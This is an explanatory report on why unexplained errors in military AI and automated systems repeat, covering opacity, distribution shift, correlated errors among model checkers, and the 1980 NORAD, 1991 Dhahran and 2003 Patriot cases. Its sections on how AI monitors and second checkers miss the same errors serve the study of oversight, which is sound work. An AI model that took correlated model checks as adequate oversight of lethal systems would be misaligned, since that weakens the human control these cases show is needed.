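# Unexplained errors by AI teammates in military operations, and how they are repeated or amplified

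## What an AI teammate is and how its errors repeat

Armed forces use software to sort intelligence, pick out objects in imagery, fly aircraft and shoot down incoming missiles. Some of this software does work that an analyst, pilot or gunner would otherwise do, and the people around it plan their own work assuming it will do its part. Some of the software's mistakes are harder to deal with than a person's because nobody can say what caused them. A unit then has to decide whether to keep using the system without knowing if the fault will come back, and other units may be running the same software.

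An unexplained error is a wrong output whose cause is still unknown when someone must next decide whether to use the system. An inquiry that finds the cause a year later may improve the next version, but it comes too late to help the units that used the system in the meantime.

### Systems that advise, identify, steer and fire

An AI teammate is a system that does part of a unit's task alongside people, with some initiative of its own. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* requires a team member to be interdependent with the other members and to have some autonomy in doing the work. A gun, helmet or map is therefore not a teammate, even if a soldier relies on it heavily.

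The committee discusses an objection to the word "teammate" from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that it implies more than designers can deliver. He prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances" that leave people clearly in charge. The committee concedes that current systems fall well short of a good teammate, but keeps the term because militaries already work with animals and because being on a team does not imply equal authority or responsibility. The term is also useful for studying errors because it draws attention to people's dependence on a system. Once they arrange their work around its output, errors in that output carry over into their work.

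Four systems in American service or testing show the range of roles a teammate can have. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence feeds and advises staff. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), it can suggest possible targets and help staff rank priorities, down to fuel and munitions. It is therefore a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. Project Maven, a computer-vision programme that usually runs inside the platform, identifies objects. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) explains that its algorithms locate them in satellite imagery, video and radar. A third system steers an uncrewed jet, one of a new class that the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. *US Air Force F-22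 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a fighter pilot giving the jet high-level directives. The fourth is the Phalanx gun on Navy ships. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the steps it performs automatically include detecting, evaluating, tracking and engaging anti-ship missiles. Phalanx is older automation that follows programmed rules, which shows that a system can take initiative without a trained model.

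How much harm a wrong output does depends partly on how much control people have over the system. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes the same error under both arrangements. Suppose an object-identification system flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a guard must decide how to respond, the guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and does not act on the alert. If the same software is in a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, the weapon may fire at the man, possibly with nobody in communications range to prevent it.

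Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that they can intervene effectively. Wood and Rebera note that supervisors may understand the system poorly or lack the time to intervene. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Oversight can also change during a system's life. The head of US Army Cyber Command described constantly refining human oversight and possibly releasing software agents to do some work by themselves (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). A fault that reviewers used to catch could then start to have effects, even though the software had not changed.

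### Three reasons why an error stays unexplained

An AI system is opaque when its users, and sometimes its developers, cannot trace why it gave a particular output. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent engineer might be able to follow any single connection in it, but there are far too many to check. Developers may also retrain the model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. A model is opaque in principle when training has set part of the program itself, and nobody may be able to tell which features came from the designers and which from statistical patterns in the data.

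In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) divided opacity slightly differently, into deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy and the scale of machine-learning algorithms. For military errors, it helps to treat secrecy separately, because an official with the right clearance can lift it but still be unable to understand how the neural network works.

Missing records are a more ordinary obstacle. To reconstruct an error, an investigator needs at least the input, the model version, the score it produced and what the operator saw. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.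 When asked whether AI was the source of the error, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used, then added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described. It therefore remains unclear whether there was a software error. A routine log of which tools were used in each strike would have shown whether AI was used, though not how the model reached its output. Record-keeping may be getting worse. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database.

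In other cases the facts exist but are secret. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, describes a classified process that uses an unreadable model, so outsiders cannot see the decision and even insiders cannot fully understand it. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, adds that legislators may not learn why AI-powered weapons fail, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Senate Democrats asked whether AI had helped select the target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), published the following month, found no confirmation either way. In such a case, someone inside the government may know the answer, but that does not help an allied unit running the same software.

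### How a trained model can be confidently wrong

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, or parameters. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains for non-technical readers how it works. The function takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three for each coloured one. It combines these numbers with its parameters to produce a score, such as 0.93 for "vehicle present". During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the function on examples with known answers, measures how far the scores are from those answers, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap. The developers then usually freeze the parameters and put the model to use. If a score is above a set threshold, such as 0.8, the software takes an action, such as drawing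 a box on the operator's screen. Language models work in a similar way, converting words into numbers and producing a likely next word.

A high score therefore means, roughly, that similar inputs had that answer in the training data. For ordinary inputs, relying on this resemblance is often enough to match or beat a person.

A model can make large errors on inputs unlike its training data. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with a curve drawn through eleven dots. The curve stays near the true line where the dots are close together, but a flexible curve can swing far from it in a wide gap, while still having a definite height at every point. Similarly, a model returns a score for any input, and nothing in the arithmetic forces that score to be low when the input is unfamiliar. If a typical classifier can choose only "tank", "truck" or "bus" and the camera is pointing at a combine harvester,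 it will divide its score among those three labels, and one may get nearly all of it.

AI systems can also make errors on inputs that look familiar. Stadelmann and colleagues cite a language model that was given a riddle about a surgeon "who is the boy's father" and asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. It answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to an older riddle that is common on the internet, and the model's statistical association with that version outweighed the new wording. In their hypothetical military example, a targeting model gives high confidence to a site because it matches patterns of past hostile activity, but the pattern now comes from a civilian logistics operation that began after the training data were collected.

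Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. Brittleness is the tendency to perform well in expected conditions but fail abruptly in unusual or ambiguous ones. War tends to produce distribution shift because opponents hide, move and use decoys. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites researcher Arthur Holland Michel's view that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample used to build and verify a system. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Project Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain where weather changes the landscape abruptly.

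Ordinary testing can miss this because developers usually measure accuracy on held-back examples from the same collection as the training data. Some methods can flag unfamiliar inputs, such as comparing several models or recalibrating the scores. Stadelmann and colleagues consider these methods useful but partial, because they need extra computing power and expertise, many existing systems lack them, and a model that has them can still give a wrong answer a high score.

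### How one error becomes many

An error can multiply in six ways: identical copies of a system repeat it, systems share data, one system's outputs become another's inputs, work is done faster and in greater volume, reviewers defer to the machine, or a fix creates a new fault.

The simplest way for an AI teammate's error to repeat is through copies of the same model. Given the same input, two copies will normally make the same mistake, whereas if one human gunner misreads a shape in the dust, the gunner at the next post may well read it correctly. Such copies already fly together. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a single software package, Hivemind, enabled several uncrewed jets to fly in formation and carry out air-combat tactics. The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according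 to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). These aircraft come from competing manufacturers and need not all run the same code, but if a tenth of them shared one flawed component, fifty aircraft would have the flaw. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared fault makes several systems or safeguards fail.

The shared fault may lie in the data instead. Suppose three programs from three companies all draw on a database that still lists a clinic as a barracks. All three will identify the clinic as a barracks, and replacing any of them will not correct the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can do harm with faulty intelligence it did not create, because it can carry the fault into operational decisions faster, on a larger scale, and with fewer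 opportunities to verify the intelligence.

Errors can also pass from one program to the next. An identification model labels a building, a second program ranks it among possible targets, and a third matches it to a weapon. Information about uncertainty tends to get lost along the way. The first model may label the building "barracks" with a confidence score of 0.6, but pass on only the label. Drawing on the experience of civilian technology firms, Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, warns that errors in automated systems can cascade through several subsystems almost at once. Bellotti adds that errors can also spread more slowly when systems share data, because models end up retraining on other models' output, which may include mistakes that nobody caught.

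Speed and volume matter even when the error rate is low. Airwars reports that a former director of the agency that runs Project Maven put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. One person checking all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds. Small error rates also add up within a single task. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right on 95% of image patches. If the errors are independent, an item that takes 30 patches has a 78.5% chance of at least one wrong result.

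Reviewers can pass errors on as well as stop them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, even when the output is wrong. It contributed to American Patriot batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. A long run of good results probably strengthens this bias. Bellotti describes a similar problem in engineering, where computer clocks fail so rarely that programmers build no checks for clock failure, and a failure can damage power grids and medical equipment. In Bellotti's account, automation can make failures less common but far more serious.

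Finally, repairing one error can introduce others. If operators report false alarms, developers can raise the alarm threshold, but the system will then miss more real threats. If they retrain the model on the cases it got wrong, they also change parameters that govern its other responses, so it may behave differently on inputs it used to handle well. Developers who don't know what caused the original error won't know where to look for any side effects, and the update will carry them to every copy of the system.

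A simple formula shows how some of these factors combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers describe no real system:

expected repeats = error chance per use × uses per hour per copy × copies × hours until the fault is fixed

If 50 copies of an AI teammate are each used twice an hour, and each use has a 0.01 chance of producing the error, the fleet will average one error an hour (0.01 × 2 × 50). If finding the cause takes 72 hours, the error will repeat about 72 times. Grounding all the copies after three hours would limit the repeats to about three, while waiting two weeks for a software update would allow about 336.

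The formula counts wrong outputs before review and leaves out errors that spread into other systems. It also gives an average, which may misrepresent a brittle system. An error chance of 0.01 could mean one mistake in every hundred uses, spread evenly. It could also mean no mistakes for weeks and then dozens in one afternoon, when all 50 copies are operating in the same dust storm. The second pattern is worse for a commander, because the weeks without mistakes look like proof that the system works.

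### Why a second check may add little

The natural response to an error-prone system is to have something else check it. This helps less if the checker and the system miss the same things.

If two checkers each miss 10% of the same 1,000 wrong outputs and their misses are independent, the first misses 100 and the second misses a tenth of those, so 10 errors, or 1%, go undetected. But if half of each checker's misses share a cause, such as an outdated map that both consult, both checkers miss the same 50 errors. Each also misses another 50 of the remaining 950 for separate reasons, and about three of these coincide by chance. In total, about 53 errors, or 5%, go undetected. The second checker therefore reduces undetected errors by about half, compared with nine tenths if the misses were independent.

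Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to fall on the same inputs, so that a second opinion adds less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact expression for their effect. If the checkers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

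With both rates at 10% this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The example of the outdated map corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

Gorbett and colleagues then measured the correlation for pairs of language models that judged the same true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. It averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. By the expression above, two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss 4.2% of errors at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if they were independent. In the experiment, pairing models from different families helped only slightly. Both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements, against 9.8% for pairs within a family, and the order reversed with a different type of classifier. Individual checkers varied so much in accuracy that this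 mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

Better models still repeat each other's errors, and may do so more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

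Larger panels run into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts, and found that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% that nine equally accurate independent voters would reach. These studies all used written material, so their percentages do not carry over to radar or video, but the same arithmetic applies there, and agreement between models is still not proof that they are right.

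A person is often a better second checker than another model, because people and trained models tend to make mistakes on different inputs. This advantage depends on the person having new evidence, such as fresh imagery or a call to someone on the ground. An analyst who has only the software's summary, or who looks up a building in the same database that caused the software's error, will miss much of what the software missed.

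## Repeated computer faults before AI: the missile warnings of 1980 and Dhahran in 1991

Errors recurred in military computers long before armed forces used trained models. Two American cases differ in what people knew when the error returned. In June 1980, missile-warning computers raised false alarms of a Soviet attack twice in four days, and nobody knew why after the first alarm. In February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming missile because of a clock error. The Army had learned of that error two weeks earlier and had already written a correction.

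### False warnings of a Soviet attack

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, collected data from warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to these posts, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine-launched attack with the sensors' own data. NORAD constantly sent the posts a filler message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same layout as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

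*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructed the events of 3 June for the Senate Armed Services Committee. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, since they would have only minutes to escape a real attack. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

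The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, lists the false numbers that followed. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly landed already.

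Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, a meeting of senior commanders, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference prompted further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

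NORAD's staff never saw the false numbers on their own screen, because its data came by another route. They also could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts.

### Why the fault returned three days later

On 5 June Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated a fact sheet that called the cause "as yet undetermined". There had already been one warning sign on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the alternate centre's showed 9,000. Staff recognised this as an anomaly and NORAD began to investigate, but it had not found the cause by 3 June.

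After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD installed a "software trap" to catch the error if it recurred. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the error and isolate the faulty equipment, according to a NORAD talking paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. The trap did not identify the error in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

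Reproducing an intermittent fault is a sensible way to find it, but NORAD did this on computers still connected to the command posts because it had no separate test system. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) records that NORAD had earlier recommended an isolated computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. In November 1979, test data had entered the live warning system and caused another false alarm. NORAD's separate test facility, which cost $16 million, did not begin operating until September 1980.

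SAC's procedures also explain why the second alarm had the same effect as the first. The duty officer's instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack still applied on 6 June, although everyone involved knew that NORAD's messages were unreliable. SAC later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions. A Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive says that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued orders on 12 and 27 June not to raise the readiness of forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. Commanders could have adopted such a rule on 3 June, since it did not depend on knowing the cause. However, the comparison uses up some of the few minutes that bombers would have to escape.

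### The failed chip and the missing checks

Investigators traced the false numbers to an integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, the device that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. The 46-cent chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros in the filler message with 2s, which is why the posts saw different numbers.

The diagnosis was convincing but incomplete. A chip that inserts 2s can turn zeros into 200 or 2,020, but that does not obviously explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and concluded that it had not caused the failure. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. By then NORAD had switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware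 and software, so it could take the suspect equipment out of service without fully knowing how the part had failed.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also blamed the design of the system around the chip. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), found too few software checks on outgoing warning messages. The format of the filler message made this worse, because a single wrong digit could turn it into an attack warning. NORAD replaced the filler with an ordinary communications test message that contained no missile counts. It also added programs to check each outgoing message against the data used to build it, and a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. These changes guarded against a false count from any faulty component in the message system, which replacing the chip alone would not have done.

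Official accounts disagree about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater said the country had not been close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly and taken only reversible precautions. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". The record of 3 June supports the senators about that night. But the officers' confidence depended heavily on the sensors showing nothing, and they could not always count on that. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the track of one appeared to threaten the United States. If the chip had failed during that launch, the officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the numbers. Brown was concerned instead that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

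### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit assigned to protect the nearby air base, did not fire. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes the battery's battalion commander watching on a monitor in an underground bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the base.

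GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains what went wrong. When a Patriot's radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar then processes signals only from that area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile.

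The position of the gate depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second since the computer was last switched on. To use this count in its prediction, the software had to convert it into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by 0.1. Computers store numbers in binary, and a tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. Its digits run 0.000110011001100… and never end. The Patriot's computer had room for only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest and stored a number that was too small by about 0.000000095. The converted time therefore lost that fraction of a second with every tick:

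0.000000095 seconds × 10 ticks per second × 3,600 seconds per hour × 100 hours ≈ 0.34 seconds

A third of a second matters when the target is a Scud, which flies at about five times the speed of sound. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
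| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width, and from then on the system could not track a Scud. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

The error had done little harm in the conditions the Patriot's designers expected. They had built the system to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in place and some ran for days.

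### Two weeks of warning

Israeli crews found the problem because they recorded their systems' performance. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had chosen not to use external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The error grew in proportion to time, so Army officials could have done a simple calculation to find that the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

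The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify how long was too long. Alpha Battery must have begun its last continuous run at about that time. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. The Army had taken five days to produce the correction and ten to deliver it. Officials attributed the delivery time to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

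Crews could have avoided the error without the new software by switching the computer off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The message of 21 February could have included an instruction to do this every eight hours. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) blames the accident on a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. This is part of a wider theory that traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. The dates fit this explanation. Crews did not know that running the system for four days would disable it, and the people who understood the fault were unaware of how crews were using it.

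### What carries over to trained models

The Patriot's error resembles distribution shift, with long run times as the unfamiliar condition. Many batteries ran the same software but did not all fail together, because the size of the error depended on how recently each crew had restarted its computer. A crew that restarted every morning could have used the system for months without trouble. Similarly, one unit's good experience with a model may be a poor guide to how it will perform for a unit that uses it differently.

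Once engineers understood the Patriot's error, they could predict it exactly. It grew in proportion to the hours since restart, so they could set a safe limit on running time. Trained models rarely have such a simple limit, because their accuracy depends on many features of the input at once. Developers can warn users about conditions in which a model has already failed, but they cannot calculate all its other limits.

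Repairs to a trained model are also harder to verify. GAO's reviewers read the Patriot's code, identified the instructions that caused the error and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. Investigators may find a trained model's error easier to reproduce than NORAD found its chip's fault, because the same version of the model will usually give the same output for a saved input. But they may find no single faulty parameter to replace, and retraining may correct the output for that input while leaving the model wrong on similar ones.

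Restarting the computer worked as a stopgap without a diagnosis, but it does not correct an error in a trained model, because the model's parameters stay the same. The other stopgap, comparing the output with independent evidence, can still work with a trained model. The officers in 1980 could make this comparison because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty chip.

An AI teammate also contains ordinary chips, clocks and code, which can fail as they did in 1980 and 1991. When the teammate makes an unexplained error, investigators should check those parts before they blame the model, because they may be able to find and fix a fault there.

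## Patriot missiles and two friendly aircraft in 2003

Twelve years after the clock error at Dhahran, Patriot batteries returned to the Gulf to protect the forces invading Iraq from ballistic missiles. They did that job well, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. Patriot's software followed rules that programmers had written and was not a trained model, but it did part of its crews' work by identifying targets and, in one mode, firing at them. The second shoot-down followed from a precaution that commanders had taken after the first.

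### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its software labels the objects that the radar tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. It uses each object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, according to a 2024 comparison of Patriot with a similar Navy system by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In IFF, the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically.

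In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats, but a person must authorise each launch, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the software launches missiles unless a person stops it, so the operator is "on the loop".

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, asked an engineer at the main contractor where its automatic mode came from. The engineer said the designers had adapted the rules from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the 1970s (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Safeguard was meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Its automatic mode was also close to all or nothing, so operators had few ways to influence a decision once they had switched it on.

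Early studies, including some by Hawley, suggested that the rules were too brittle to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Scuds arrived too fast for a person to handle every step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war very confident in the system. CSET notes that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

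Hawley had warned against this in 1992, when he worked at the Army's air-defence school and wrote a paper applying existing research on people and automation to air defence. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but did not persuade them. The Army later cut its crews' training and experience. After the 2003 losses, a specialist from the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley did not publish it until 2005, so the story rests on his own account. He also admits that researchers in his field can predict well what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how many.

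### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

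The software had labelled the Tornado a missile because its flight path fitted the programmed criteria. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

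An IFF reply would have prevented the launch. Ground crew had confirmed before take-off that the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode was working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, which the cockpit display might not have shown. The airmen could use the procedure for returning without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed.

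The battery could also have sent a query in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. A power failure might also have stopped the Tornado's Mode 1 replies, so loading the codes might not have saved the aircraft. The board still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider airspace picture that might have helped them recognise the Tornado. The board thought the poor connection might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. If so, the lack of this equipment weakened two safeguards, which is a small common-cause failure.

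The crew had followed their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms.

American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the IFF failure as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful for preventing a repeat because better IFF sets would only make failures rarer. Any battery with the same broad criteria could still misclassify an aircraft whose set had failed.

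### The standby order and the F/A-18

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots had come to fear flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

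Patriot commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. Hawley says that after the first shoot-down, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The software could not fire with no launcher ready.

This precaution changed the effect of a routine order to make the launchers ready. In semi-automatic mode, making a launcher ready and authorising a shot are separate steps. In automatic mode with the launchers on standby, only the standby setting prevented a launch. If the software already had a hostile track, the order to make them ready was in effect an order to fire.

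On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to their aircraft carrier. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too and concluded that the battery itself was the target.

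By Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher engaged the track. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two interceptors hit the jet within ten seconds of its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, seeing the launch.

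Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it took no disciplinary action, and its public summary gave no details. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. He considers this unfair because he thinks the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

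The accounts also differ about what the radars detected. Central Command said that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, but did not explain why. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a missile that did not exist. The PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor, uses its own seeker as it nears the target. In Hawley's account, the seeker found no ballistic missile where the software had predicted one, but found the F/A-18.

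During the war, Patriot crews sometimes saw incoming missiles that did not exist, and at other times saw friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, according to a 2004 press account in the AI Incident Database. A journalist in one command post watched a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

*Machine Failing* cites an explanation from Theodore Postol, a weapons scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called it an informed guess. He suggested that when two Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a "ghost track" that looked like a ballistic missile. If he is right, the second battery's report could not confirm the first, because the second radar had helped to create the false track. Even if he is wrong, the two batteries were likely to make correlated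 errors because they used the same kind of radar and software. Central Command found, however, that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. In 2003, crews who had to use Patriot the day after an incident had far less information.

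A second look might not have saved the Tornado either. CSET states that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The British summary also describes the Patriot crew as launching the missile at the Tornado themselves. If a person did authorise that shot, the standby order gave operators another chance to look at the same misleading screen. It did not correct the criteria or supply the missing data.

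### What a one-in-a-million error yields

The Defense Science Board's figures show that friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a very accurate system could shoot down friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it protected. The board's task force counted eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). That is about 4,600 friendly flights for every enemy missile, though the task force gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1.

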